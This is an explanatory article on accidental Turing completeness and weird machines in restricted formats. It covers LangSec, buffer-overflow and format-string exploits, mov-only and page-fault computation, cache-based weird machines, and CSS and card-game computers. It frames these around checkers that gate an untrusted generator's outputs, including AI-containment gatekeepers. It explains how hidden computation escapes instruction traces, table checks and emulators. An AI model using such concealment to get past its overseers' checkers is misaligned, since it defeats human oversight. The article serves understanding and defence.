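# Accidental Turing completeness and weird machines in restricted formats

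## Restricted formats, Turing completeness and weird machines

A restricted format is a language or file type designed to express less than a general programming language. Stylesheets, images, fonts, configuration files and most network messages are restricted formats. They describe a page, a picture or a request, and they leave out the loops and variables that programmers use to compute. Since the 1990s, security researchers and hobbyists have shown that many of these formats can still carry programs. Some of the programs use features that work as documented, others use bugs, and a few have given attackers control of the machine that opened the file. This matters because many people rely on the formats' limits for safety, assuming that a file which only describes something cannot do anything.

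Suppose an untrusted generator, which could be a person, a search procedure or an AI system, may answer only in a restricted format, and a checker inspects each answer before anything acts on it. The practical question is whether the restriction holds. Browser makers face this question whenever a user loads a stranger's page, and it now comes up between software agents too. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language in which agents exchange messages and teach each other new vocabulary. Every message, including any new vocabulary, stays within a class of grammars simple enough for a program to check completely. Some proposals for containing powerful AI systems also depend on such a restriction holding, with higher stakes. They would place a checker, called a gatekeeper, between the generator and the world to let through only outputs that pass.

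### What a checker can decide

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It has a control unit with finitely many states and an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under its reading head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Nobody has found a method of calculation that a Turing machine cannot carry out. A format is Turing-complete if inputs written in it can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited memory and time. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so the term describes what a system's rules allow, ignoring limits on its memory.

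Turing also showed that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers every instance of it correctly.

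Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything one might want to check about a program. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program will output a certain password. Given any program P, one could write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password only if P halts, so the tool would solve the halting problem.

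A format that becomes Turing-complete is therefore much harder to check. The online catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* notes that in a weaker language it is often easy to prove that an input terminates, uses a bounded amount of resources and has no side effects, or that two implementations of a protocol agree. No general method can settle these questions for a Turing-complete format. A checker can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts what it should exclude, since a checker that rejects every input is sound. But no checker can be sound, accept every harmless input and always give an answer. Questions with a built-in limit also stay decidable. For example, one can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps.

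### The ladder of language classes

Several grades of computational power lie below Turing completeness. Here, a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates them. Noam Chomsky ranked grammars in the 1950s by how freely their rules may rewrite symbols. The table shows the usual hierarchy, plus the deterministic context-free languages, which later theorists added.

| Class | Example | Machine that suffices | Does a string belong? | Does the grammar generate any string? | Do two grammars generate the same strings? |
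|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ab, repeated any number of times | Finite automaton (a fixed set of states) | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | Some number of a's, then equally many b's | The same, with a stack | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free | Even-length palindromes of a's and b's, such as abba | The same, with the ability to guess | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
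| Context-sensitive | Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order | Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the input | Decidable, often slowly | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Unrestricted | Programs, paired with inputs on which they halt | Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long run of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. With a stack, it can push one marker for each a and remove one for each b. To recognize palindromes, the machine must also guess when to stop pushing and start removing, because nothing in the string marks its middle. One stack is not enough to check for equal runs of a's, b's and c's, because matching the b's to the a's empties the stack before the c's arrive.

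*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, an influential 2011 article by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, equates deterministic grammars with unambiguous ones, which give each string a single structure. Palindromes are a counterexample, because their usual grammar is unambiguous but no deterministic stack machine accepts exactly these strings. The difference matters to a designer who wants to check that two grammars generate the same strings, since the known method works only for deterministic grammars.

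More general classes of language are also harder to parse. According to Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a survey presented in May 2026, parsing takes time proportional to the input's length for deterministic context-free languages and up to the cube of that length for context-free ones. *Category Theory for Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2022) recounts that the problem is complete for polynomial space for context-sensitive grammars, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and possibly enormous time. For the most general class, *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) describes the requirement as a "yes" in finite time for every string that belongs, without ever having to answer "no". A recognizer in the security sense, which is code that only decides whether an input belongs to a defined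 language, must however always stop.

The ladder is only a rough guide to how hard real formats are to check. Many formats contain a length field, a number that specifies how much data follows, so that "3aaa" is valid and "4a" is not. Context-free grammars cannot express this in general, so such formats fall among the context-sensitive languages. Yet Lucas and colleagues also describe a class built around length fields, the calc-regular languages, that a program can parse in linear time. They also point out that most practical formats are finite languages, because a 32-bit length field limits how much data can follow. In principle, a lookup table could therefore check every input, but it would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

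It also ranks only the task of recognizing a string, not what happens once a program acts on it. The LangSec literature sometimes conflates the two. Sassaman and colleagues state that SQL, the standard language for querying databases, became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries, and that validating it is therefore hopeless. But Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, note that three major database systems parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. Both statements can be true if "valid" has two meanings. It is easy to decide whether a query is well formed, but undecidable whether a well-formed recursive query ever finishes or returns something it should not.

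### From exploit writing to weird machines

A program that reads input changes state as it reads, and each symbol helps to select the next step. The program's code supplies the possible steps and the input determines their order, much as a processor supplies instructions and machine code arranges them. In this sense, anything whose behaviour depends on its input is an interpreter, whether or not anyone built it to run programs. The organisers of LangSec, a workshop series on language-theoretic security, conclude that validating input "is not essentially different from program verification". Calling a device an interpreter adds little if it reads only "on" and "off", but it becomes informative as the number of possible steps grows, and there are often more of them than the programmer thinks. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College,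 explains that a parser runs on a general-purpose processor and, unless its code is correct on every possible input, tends to give whoever writes the input the use of the processor's full power.

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how exploit writers reached this view through practice. The classic case is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory for incoming text but copies the text without checking its length. Text that is too long runs past the end and overwrites neighbouring data, including the return address, which determines where the processor continues after the current function. In a well-known 1996 article, the pseudonymous Aleph One explained how such text could carry machine code and point the return address at it. Readers concentrated on the machine code, but Bratus and colleagues emphasise that the target's own code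 did the copying and made the jump.

Later techniques did not need injected code. In 1997 the researcher Solar Designer arranged the overflowing data so that the processor returned into a library routine already in memory. Tim Newsham chained several such calls in 2000, and within half a year Gerardo Richarte presented a way to write "any program, or almost any program" in this style. Attackers could also use other parts of the target, such as a memory allocator that kept its free blocks in a linked list, with the links stored next to the blocks. If an overflow altered those links, the allocator's routine tidying would copy four bytes chosen by the attacker to an address the attacker had also chosen. Exploit writers treated this copy operation as an instruction, gave it a mnemonic and programmed with it.

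Bratus named the result. According to *What are Weird Machines?*, the expression first appeared in his invited talk at a 2009 event called RSS. A weird machine is an unintended computer inside a system, which someone programs through the system's inputs. Bratus, in *Hacking & Computer Science*, a talk from December 2010, put the idea as "One intended machine, endless weird machines". In 2011 Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, described what bugs do to the set of states a program can occupy: the set explodes. Many of the added states are weird states, which match no state of the intended machine and no normal step between its states. The exploit moves the system from one weird state to the next. (Dullien turned the idea into a formal definition in 2017.)

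Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its owners believed impossible. A working exploit does prove that the weird machine exists, but years without an exploit may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough.

Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman reached the same conclusion through parsing theory. In 2005 Patterson had built a defence against malicious database queries that compared each incoming query with a grammar of the permitted ones. In 2009 she and Sassaman, a privacy researcher at K.U. Leuven, began to formalise the general approach, and with Bratus and others they presented it in talks and articles over the next two years. Sassaman died in July 2011, before most of the articles appeared. Their approach, language-theoretic security (LangSec), treats every input as a program in a formal language and requires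 a recognizer to accept the whole input before any other code processes it. *The Science of Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2011) makes the strongest claim for LangSec, that a huge share of insecurity comes from protocols and message formats that nobody can process securely without solving unsolvable problems.

The founding papers support that claim with telling examples but do not count vulnerabilities, so the size of the share remains a conjecture. Several of the examples, including the buffer overflow, involve only an unchecked length, not an undecidable question. The narrower thesis that code which checks input in scattered places rarely enforces the language its author had in mind is better supported. Sassaman and colleagues also concede that a provably correct parser reduces the attack surface but does not make a system unexploitable.

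### Three aims and three routes

In *Page Fault Liberation Army*, Bratus and Bangert (2013) wished for a scale finer than Turing completeness and better suited to the power of exploits. Turing completeness falls short partly because it measures only one of the three aims a restriction can serve.

- **Expressiveness** is the range of computations that inputs in the format can describe.
- **Resource use** is the time and memory that an input can consume.
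- **Authority** is what a computation can read, change or trigger outside itself.

Expressiveness, resource use and authority can vary independently. A format without loops, in which each definition repeats the previous one twice, yields more than a billion copies after thirty definitions, while a strict step limit bounds the running time of any program in a Turing-complete language. A valve controller that accepts only "open" and "close" has almost the least expressive input language possible, but the wrong command at the wrong moment can flood a plant. Conversely, a program that can compute anything but can only draw on a screen has little authority, at least while its interpreter behaves as intended. Sassaman and colleagues argue that computational power is itself a privilege, which designers should grant sparingly. That is sound advice where an attacker can use that power for something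 else, but reducing expressiveness does not by itself reduce authority. When an attacker inserts extra commands into a database query, as their technical report describes, the database runs them with whatever privileges the legitimate query had.

O'Connor's agent language is a current design that handles these aims separately. Its grammar limits expressiveness, and declared limits cap the resources that a vocabulary extension may use. What a receiving agent does with a valid message is a matter of authority and depends on the agent. In the abstract for LangSec's May 2026 workshop, O'Connor calls formal limits on what agents can express to each other "a necessary condition" for enforcing human intent, so other conditions may also be needed.

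There are three main ways around a restriction. In the first, data acts as code. The input is valid and the interpreter follows its specification, but the specified features turn out to allow computation. In a 2013 talk, *Revisiting "Trusting Trust" for binary toolchains*, Bratus, Bangert and bx argued that unintended computation could occur even if every tool that builds and loads programs were free of bugs and received only well-formed files. SQL's recursive queries are another example.

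The second route is composition, in which parts that are each simple enough to check combine into something that is not. For example, one deterministic context-free grammar can require equally many a's and b's, followed by any number of c's, while another requires any number of a's, followed by equally many b's and c's. The strings that satisfy both have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order, and form a context-sensitive language. In general, it is undecidable whether any string satisfies two such grammars. A pair of them can describe the complete halting runs of a Turing machine, with one grammar checking the odd-numbered steps and the other the even-numbered ones, so deciding whether any string satisfies both would solve the halting problem.

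The third route uses the interpreter's bugs and undocumented behavior, which let an input push the real machine into weird states, as buffer overflows do. An attack can combine the three routes, and Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, describe the usual cause as a mixture of bugs and features.

The format-string attack closely combines the routes. The C function printf prints text according to a template, and one documented template code makes it write the number of characters printed so far to an address in memory. The template is therefore data acting as code, which is harmless while programmers write it. Some programs, however, passed a user's text to printf as the template, a fault in how two sound parts were combined. Since the program had supplied no address for the code to use, printf treated whatever value it found in the address's place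 as the address and wrote there, which put the machine in a weird state. Sassaman and colleagues note that the template codes form a regular language, so a finite automaton can reject any user text that contains one. This check blocks little legitimate input because ordinary users don't need the codes. When legitimate inputs need the same features an attacker would compute with, a recognizer for the full format accepts both, and the designer has to remove features from the format or authority from its interpreter.

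## Computing with mov instructions, page faults and loader tables

It is hard to guess how many features a language can lose before it can no longer compute. The x86 processors in most personal computers have hundreds of instructions for arithmetic, comparison and jumping. They also have one called mov, which only copies data. It can put a constant into a register (a small store inside the processor), or copy a word from memory into a register or from a register into memory. It cannot compare two values or choose which instruction runs next. A language with mov as its only instruction therefore looks very restricted.

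In 2013 the Cambridge computer scientist Stephen Dolan proved in *mov is Turing-complete* that mov instructions, plus a single jump at the end of the program, can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier designs for one-instruction computers either used an instruction that combined several operations, such as "subtract, and jump if the result is zero or less", or attached arithmetic circuits to special memory addresses. Dolan used neither method. He also ruled out having mov write other instructions into memory for the processor to run next, because those instructions would then do the computing.

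### Dolan's proof

The proof starts with a way to compare two memory addresses. The program stores 0 at the first address, stores 1 at the second, and then loads the value at the first address.

| Step | Both addresses are 100 | The addresses are 100 and 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Store 0 at the first address | 100 holds 0 | 100 holds 0 |
| Store 1 at the second address | 100 holds 1 | 100 holds 0, 102 holds 1 |
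| Load from the first address | Result: 1 | Result: 0 |

The result is 1 if the addresses are equal, because the second store overwrites the first, and 0 if they differ. The two stores erase whatever the addresses held before, so Dolan gives each symbol of the Turing machine's alphabet its own address, whose contents do not matter, and the program compares two symbols by comparing their addresses.

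To act on the result, Dolan's program writes two candidate values into neighbouring words of memory, then loads from the address of the first word plus the result. A result of 0 fetches the first value and a result of 1 fetches the second. This lookup replaces a conditional such as "if the symbols match, use the new value, otherwise keep the old one". Adding the result to the address requires no real arithmetic, because the first address is always even and the addition only fills in its last binary digit.

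A Turing machine's head moves one cell at a time, so the simulation needs quick access only to the current cell and its neighbours. Dolan splits the tape into the current cell and two stacks, one for the cells to its left and one for those to its right, each with the nearest cell on top. To move right, the program pushes the current cell onto the left stack and pops the next one from the right stack. Each cell holds a symbol's address and the address of the next cell in its stack, so a push or a pop takes only a few loads and stores.

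The Turing machine's rules are stored as linked lists, one for each state, and each rule identifies the next state by the address of its list. On each pass through the program, the code tests one rule against the current symbol, and later steps use the resulting 0 or 1 to select from two-entry tables. If the rule matches, the program writes the new symbol, moves the head and turns to the next state's rules. If it does not match, running the same instructions leaves the tape and head position unchanged. They write the old symbol back, push the current cell onto one stack and pop it off again, then move on to the next rule in the list.

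When no rules are left, the simulated machine should halt, so the program uses a two-entry table to select address 0 and tries to load from it. That address is invalid, so the load fails and the program stops. A Turing machine may also run forever, but a finite list of mov instructions always finishes, so the program ends with a jump back to its beginning. The jump is unconditional, and mov instructions still do all the conditional logic. Dolan also shows that four registers are enough for any such program, because a ring of memory cells can replace the others.

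### A compiler that emits only mov

Dolan joked that chip makers could drop every instruction except `mov`, as long as "someone else implements the compiler." Two years later, the security researcher domas (2015) presented such a compiler in *The M/o/Vfuscator*. It translates programs from a toy language with eight commands, and a translator from BASIC to that language already existed.

A usable compiler must support conditions, loops and arithmetic on real data, but in a program made of mov instructions every instruction runs on every pass. The solution was to give each variable a dummy copy. A two-entry table determines whether a write goes to the real variable or the copy, so a step that should be skipped still runs but changes only the copy. To jump, the program records the target address and switches to dummy data. The instructions in between still run, continuing into the next pass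 if necessary, until execution reaches the target address and the program switches back to real data. Arithmetic uses lookup tables. To add 1 to a byte, for example, the program loads an entry from a table that lists the successor of each of the 256 possible values.

The compiler's author also found a way to eliminate the last jump. During setup, the program registers its own beginning with the operating system as the code to run after an illegal instruction. Its last instruction is a form of mov that the processor rejects as illegal, so the operating system sends execution back to the start. The operating system's error handling now performs the loop, which therefore can't be found by examining the list of instructions alone.

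The compiler was meant to frustrate reverse engineers, who normally work out a program's structure from its comparisons and jumps. It also shows that banning kinds of instruction does little to restrict a program. Programs limited to mov could still compute anything, given some way to repeat instructions. They would also keep most of their authority, since mov can read and write all the memory the operating system lets them use. If the system maps input and output into that memory, mov can handle those as well.

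### Computing with page faults

Also in 2013, in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, Bangert, Bratus and colleagues made an x86 processor compute without completing a single instruction. Unlike Dolan's programs, which consist of instructions, theirs consist of tables that the kernel, the core of the operating system, normally fills in to manage memory and handle errors.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables. Each entry in these tables covers a page of 4,096 bytes. If a program uses an address without a valid entry, the processor raises a page fault. The processor then interrupts the program, looks up the fault's handler in another table, and pushes a four-byte error code onto the stack for the handler to read. A register called the stack pointer holds the address of the top of the stack. The stack grows downwards in memory, so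 the push lowers the stack pointer by 4.

On a 32-bit x86 system, the kernel can also make a fault trigger a task switch. The processor then saves most of its registers in a memory area that belongs to the old task and loads the registers of a new one. These include a stack pointer, the location of a new set of page tables and the address of the fault handler's first instruction. Bangert and colleagues made that last address invalid, so the processor faults again when it tries to fetch the instruction, switches to another task and faults there too. Each switch changes memory, even though the processor never completes an instruction.

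Each round can subtract 1 from a number. The machine represents a number v as the stack pointer value 4v. The processor loads this value, pushes the error code, which lowers it to 4(v − 1), and saves the result at the next fault. If v is 0, the stack pointer cannot go any lower and the push fails. The processor then raises a double fault, the error for a fault that occurs during the handling of another. Double faults have their own entry in the table of handlers, and this entry leads to a different task. A zero thus sends the computation one way and any other number sends it another way, which makes a conditional branch. Bangert and colleagues call the resulting instruction movdbz:

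```
movdbz destination, source, next, branch

if source is 0:   destination = 0,            continue at branch
otherwise:        destination = source - 1,   continue at next
```

The source and destination can be different memory cells because the page tables change halfway through. When the processor loads a task, it reads the stack pointer from the source's page. The new page tables then map the same virtual address to the destination's page, so the processor later saves the stack pointer there. The new page tables also bring in a new table of handlers, so each instruction has its own "next" and "branch".

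The designers of x86 tried to prevent endless task switching. The processor marks a task as busy when entering it and will not enter it again until something clears the mark. But the mark is in ordinary memory, and the page tables can place it where the processor saves its registers. Each save then overwrites the mark with a cleared copy, so the processor can enter the task again.

The trick works only for task entries at the end of a page, and the table of tasks covers at most 16 pages, so a program has 16 usable slots. The processor also cannot switch from a task to itself, so consecutive instructions need different slots. The compiler assigns slots by graph colouring and inserts instructions that do nothing where 16 slots are not enough. *Instruction-less computation* (2015) describes an independent version that puts two such instructions before every real one and needs only three slots.

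Each memory cell holds a 10-bit number, because the stack pointer must stay within one page and moves in steps of 4, which allows 1,024 values. Larger cells would help little, since the machine can only count down. To add 3 and 4, it starts from the maximum, 1,023, and counts down seven times to 1,016. It then starts from 1,023 again and counts down 1,016 times, which leaves 7. According to *Instruction-less computation*, the time for an addition grows exponentially with the number of bits.

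Movdbz can imitate a subtract-and-branch instruction that earlier work had proved Turing-complete, so it is Turing-complete too, apart from the limit of finite memory. As a demonstration, Bangert and colleagues ran the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The page-fault machine computed each new generation with 31 movdbz instructions per cell. Ordinary x86 instructions drew the grid on the screen before the faults resumed. The prototype's tables take up so much space that its programs can have only a few thousand instructions.

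### What an instruction trace misses

Formal models of processors describe what each instruction does. According to Bangert and colleagues, people who analyse whether a system is trustworthy usually assume that all its computation appears in the instruction trace, the record of executed instructions. The trace stays empty while the page-fault machine runs. A checker that examined the tables entry by entry would also find nothing wrong, because every entry is well formed and uses documented features, and the program is encoded in how the tables refer to each other.

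The machine also exposed gaps in emulators, programs that imitate a processor and let analysts watch suspicious code safely. Bangert and colleagues report that none of the emulation and tracing tools they encountered reproduced all the hardware behaviour their machine needs. They attribute this to developers testing emulators mostly with popular operating systems rather than against the hardware specification. *Computing with traps* (2013), the notes that accompany the machine's code, reports that one emulator, Bochs, did run the programs correctly. A program that behaves differently under emulation can detect that it is being watched, and may then show an analyst only harmless behaviour.

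The direct danger is smaller than the computing power suggests, because normally only the kernel can write these tables, and code that controls the kernel can already do almost anything on the computer. Bangert and colleagues present their machine as neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. It gives an intruder no new authority, though it could help one who already controls the kernel to hide. The prototype is limited even for hiding, since it can only redirect control flow and write four bytes on each page. It also depends on 32-bit mode. Bangert and colleagues believed that interrupt handling in 64-bit mode has similar power, but they did not demonstrate this.

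### Tables inside executable files

Few people can write kernel tables, but every executable file contains tables of its own. Linux programs use the ELF format, which stores relocation entries next to the machine code. A compiler leaves some addresses blank because they depend on where the program and its libraries will be loaded in memory. Each relocation entry specifies how to calculate one of these addresses and where to write it, and a program called the loader works through the entries at startup. If one entry changes data that a later entry uses, the entries act like instructions that read, add and write. Rebecca Shapiro, who co-wrote the page-fault paper, presented a way to program the loader like this in 2012. Her method generalised a 2007 demonstration that unpacked disguised code using only the relocation entries of a Windows program.

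When a function throws an exception, library code must exit the unfinished functions one by one and restore the registers each one saved. DWARF tables describe how to do this for each point in the program. Some cases are complicated, so DWARF's designers included a small language of expressions with arithmetic, memory reads and conditional jumps. In 2011 James Oakley and Bratus showed that crafted tables can make the exception-handling library perform arbitrary computation without any machine code from the attacker. Because the language was meant for calculation, the surprise was mainly that a full programming language sat in a part of the file that few people inspected.

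Both kinds of program run with the permissions of the process that loads the file. Anyone who can change an executable's tables can usually change its machine code too, so the main advantage of using the tables is again concealment. An analyst who reads only the machine code will miss a program in the tables. The advantage grows if a security check covers the code but not the tables, because an attacker can then change what the executable does without changing anything the check examines.

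### Computing with the cache

The page-fault machine uses documented behaviour. Later machines compute with side effects of the processor's internal design, or microarchitecture, which manuals describe only in part. *Computing with Time*, first presented in 2021, introduced these microarchitectural weird machines. Benjamin and colleagues store bits in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A bit is 1 if a particular item is in the cache and 0 if it isn't. A program can read the bit by timing how long the item takes to load, but loading also puts the item in the cache, which overwrites the old value.

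The machines use speculative execution to calculate with these bits. Processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and running ahead. After a wrong prediction they discard the results, but changes to the cache remain. Suppose the speculative code loads an output item only after two input items have arrived, and the processor detects the wrong prediction before it can fetch either input from slow main memory. The output then enters the cache only if both inputs were already there, which makes an AND gate. The processor's registers and main memory contain no record of the gate's operation. A debugger that pauses after every instruction interrupts the speculation, so the computation fails.

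Benjamin and colleagues tested the first machine on SHA-1, a function that condenses data into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if a single bit goes wrong. All ten runs were correct, but each took about 26 minutes, and about 42% of the intermediate results passed through ordinary memory. By 2023 another group had reduced the time for the same task to less than a second.

Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2024), in *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality*, reduced it to between 39 and 56 milliseconds. Their machine, Flexo, represents each bit by two cache entries that should always differ. If the two agree, an error has occurred and the program repeats the calculation. Flexo computed SHA-1 and the AES encryption standard with at least 97.8% accuracy on eight types of Intel and AMD processor. It comes with a compiler for ordinary C code, so users no longer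 have to design the gates by hand. As a test, its developers used it to decrypt a small program at startup, which took about four to six minutes with AES.

The latest version, described by Wang, Brown and colleagues in *Transient Architectural Execution* (presented in May 2026), can do much more in a single step because it runs the processor's regular instructions during speculation instead of building everything from gates. This adds branches and flexible memory access, which Flexo lacked. It encrypts with AES 543 times faster than Flexo, which implies a time well under a millisecond. Its accuracy is 96.05%, 3.65 percentage points lower than Flexo's. The speed relies on the processor's built-in AES instructions, which Wang and colleagues note offer less disguise.

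All these machines need ordinary machine code to set them up, so they don't directly help someone who can submit only a stylesheet or an image. They matter more to anyone who checks machine code before running it. Hidden computation in the cache undermines a claim that a program cannot perform a certain calculation, or that it leaks nothing through timing. It does not invalidate a proof that the program writes only to its own memory, since discarded instructions leave registers and memory unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue, as a general statement, that a proof about a program's behaviour fails if the real processor departs from the model the proof assumes.

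*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary published with the article, argues that the only obvious way to suppress such machines is to give up the complexity that makes modern processors fast. *WeMu* (Vanspauwen, Daniel and Van Bulck, February 2026) introduced the first emulator designed for microarchitectural weird machines, which lets analysts observe some of them. The emulator imitates the effects these machines depend on without simulating the whole microarchitecture, and it has reproduced cryptographic routines with thousands of gates. Its published tests cover machines built from gates, and the faster design that runs regular instructions during speculation appeared three months later.

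## Stylesheets, card games and spreadsheets, and what counts as proof

Stylesheets are easier for a stranger to supply than kernel tables or machine code, because browsers process the stylesheets of almost every page they open. People have also found computers in card games, spreadsheets, slide shows and image files, but the strength of the proof varies widely. Many of these constructions simulate a smaller system already proved universal, meaning able to simulate every Turing machine, instead of simulating arbitrary Turing machines directly. Their results therefore depend on the conditions of the earlier proof. Rule 110 is a popular choice for the smaller system.

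### Rule 110 and its background

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at the same moment. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in two parts. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells keep their values. A single 1 among 0s develops like this:

```
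start    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0
step 3   0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0
step 4   0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0
step 5   0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0
```

In step 3, for example, the middle one of three 1s turns into 0, and a new 1 appears on the left.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal. Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) through a chain of translations. The first turns a Turing machine into a tag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step, the tag system reads the first symbol, adds the symbols assigned to it to the end of the string, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front.

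The second translation produces a cyclic tag system, which uses only the symbols Y and N and cycles through a list of strings, one per step. Each step deletes the first symbol of the working string. If that symbol was Y, the system then adds the current list string to the end of the working string, and if it was N, it adds nothing. With the list "YN, N" and the starting string Y, the successive strings are YN, NN, N and then the empty string.

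The last translation turns the cyclic tag system into a row of cells. Cook starts from a background that endlessly repeats the 14-cell pattern 00010011011111. Each step of Rule 110 only shifts this background four cells to the left. Disturbances in the background can persist as gliders, small structures that stand still or travel at a constant speed. In Cook's proof, groups of stationary gliders represent the string, while moving gliders that represent the list arrive from the right. When a separator between two list entries hits the first symbol of the string, it destroys the symbol. If the symbol was Y, the next entry passes through to the far end of the string, where gliders arriving from the left convert it into new stationary symbols. If the symbol was N, the collision leaves a structure that blocks the entry.

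Both streams of gliders must continue forever, so the starting row must contain infinitely many of them, in a repeating pattern on each side. The pattern on the right holds endless copies of the program. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, call machines "weakly universal" if they need such repeated patterns on both sides of their input. A standard universal machine gets a finite input on an otherwise blank tape. Neary and Woods explain that the repetition makes computation easier because the machine can use a fresh copy of the program at each step instead of restoring the old one.

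The proof also requires the gliders from the left to arrive at the right intervals, or they would hit the string by mistake. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that the construction works only for a restricted class of cyclic tag systems, although that class includes a universal one. Rule 110 never stops, so an observer needs a sign that the simulated machine has halted. In Cook's version, the sequence 01101001101000 appears somewhere in the row if and only if the machine halts.

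For years the simulation seemed to need exponentially more time than the original machine, because the tag system represented numbers as long runs of identical symbols. Neary and Woods found an encoding that needs only polynomially more time.

Rule 110 is Turing complete only on an infinite row. A row of fixed length has a finite number of possible patterns, so it must eventually repeat one, and a checker could in principle run it until that happens. A demonstration of Rule 110 on a fixed grid therefore does not prove Turing completeness. The proof needs a grid that can grow and a way to fill the new cells with the right background.

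### Stylesheets, with and without a user

Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) is the language that describes how web pages look. Each rule selects some elements of a page and sets their colour, size or position. In early 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein, a computer science student, presented a page that simulated Rule 110 using only HTML and CSS. *Duty calls*, a blog post signed by a developer called Jonas, explains how it worked.

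The page had a 10-by-10 grid of invisible checkboxes with visible labels, and a ticked box stood for 1. The stylesheet coloured each cell's label according to the boxes 9, 10 and 11 places earlier, which are the three nearest cells in the row above. CSS cannot tick a box, so the user ticked them by repeating a fixed series of key presses. The stylesheet hid the boxes that were meant to stay empty, so the tab key skipped them and the user had no decisions to make.

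Jonas accepted the crank but objected to the numbers 9, 10 and 11, which are right only for a grid with ten columns. The stylesheet needed new rules for a wider grid, whereas a Turing machine's table stays the same however long the input is. Eli and Jonas later agreed in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete* that the first version fell short, and they presented a repaired one. It uses links and a CSS feature that recognizes the link target the user last jumped to. That target marks the next cell to update, so one stylesheet works for every width.

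The repaired version still needs an endless page, so Eli and Jonas assume a server that keeps sending HTML as the computation requires. Their claim therefore concerns CSS as specified, with a growing page and a user who acts mechanically. They joke that this makes CSS "more" Turing-complete than C, whose fixed-length memory addresses limit how much memory a program can use.

Later pages required less from the user. *css is turing complete* presents a two-state Turing machine that only needs the user to place the mouse pointer on a marked spot within the first five seconds. After the machine halts with four 1s on its tape, it keeps writing the same symbol in the same place, so the display stops changing.

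Rebane's *x86CSS* (February 2026) is a stylesheet that runs without any action by the user. It emulates the 8086, the 16-bit ancestor of today's x86 processors, and runs C programs that an ordinary compiler has translated into 8086 machine code. It implements most of the processor's instructions but leaves out some details, such as certain flags that arithmetic should set.

The emulator's clock depends on a trick that the developer Jane Ori discovered in 2023. CSS normally prevents a value from depending on itself, so a stylesheet can't count. Conffab's *Putting the C in CSS Crimes*, a summary of a talk by Rebane, describes how three variables can form a loop, with animations passing values from one to the next. If one link adds 1, the value rises by 1 on every round. Style container queries, which apply rules depending on a variable's value, control when each animation runs. Ori's clock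 required the user to hold the pointer over the page, but Rebane's runs on its own. Her page includes a script that provides a faster, steadier clock, though the emulator also works with scripts turned off.

In *Lyra Rebane's x86CSS Emulates a Simple Intel x86 Computer In-Browser*, Halfacree presents x86CSS as a demonstration that CSS is Turing-complete. It is a weaker proof than the repaired version of the checkbox page, because the emulator has 1.5 kB of memory by default and adding more requires a new stylesheet. Fox-Epstein's first version had the same flaw. Even with a new stylesheet, an 8086 can address only about a million bytes. In practice, though, x86CSS is far more impressive, because a visitor only has to open the page for a compiled program to run.

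So far the emulator works only in browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. It uses conditionals, custom functions and style queries, which are in the CSS specifications but not yet in every browser. *Duty calls* reports that browser developers once rejected a more powerful selector, partly because they did not want CSS to become Turing-complete. Browsers have since adopted such a selector, and the conditionals and functions came later. A checker that depends on the limits of CSS therefore needs to specify which version of CSS it accepts.

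### Forced moves in Magic: The Gathering

Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game in which two players cast spells and fight with creatures. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) constructed a *Magic* position from which the rules force every move, and the forced moves carry out the steps of a Turing machine. The machine, which Yurii Rogozhin designed in the 1990s, has 2 states and 18 symbols. It is universal in the standard sense and doesn't need a repeating background pattern on its tape.

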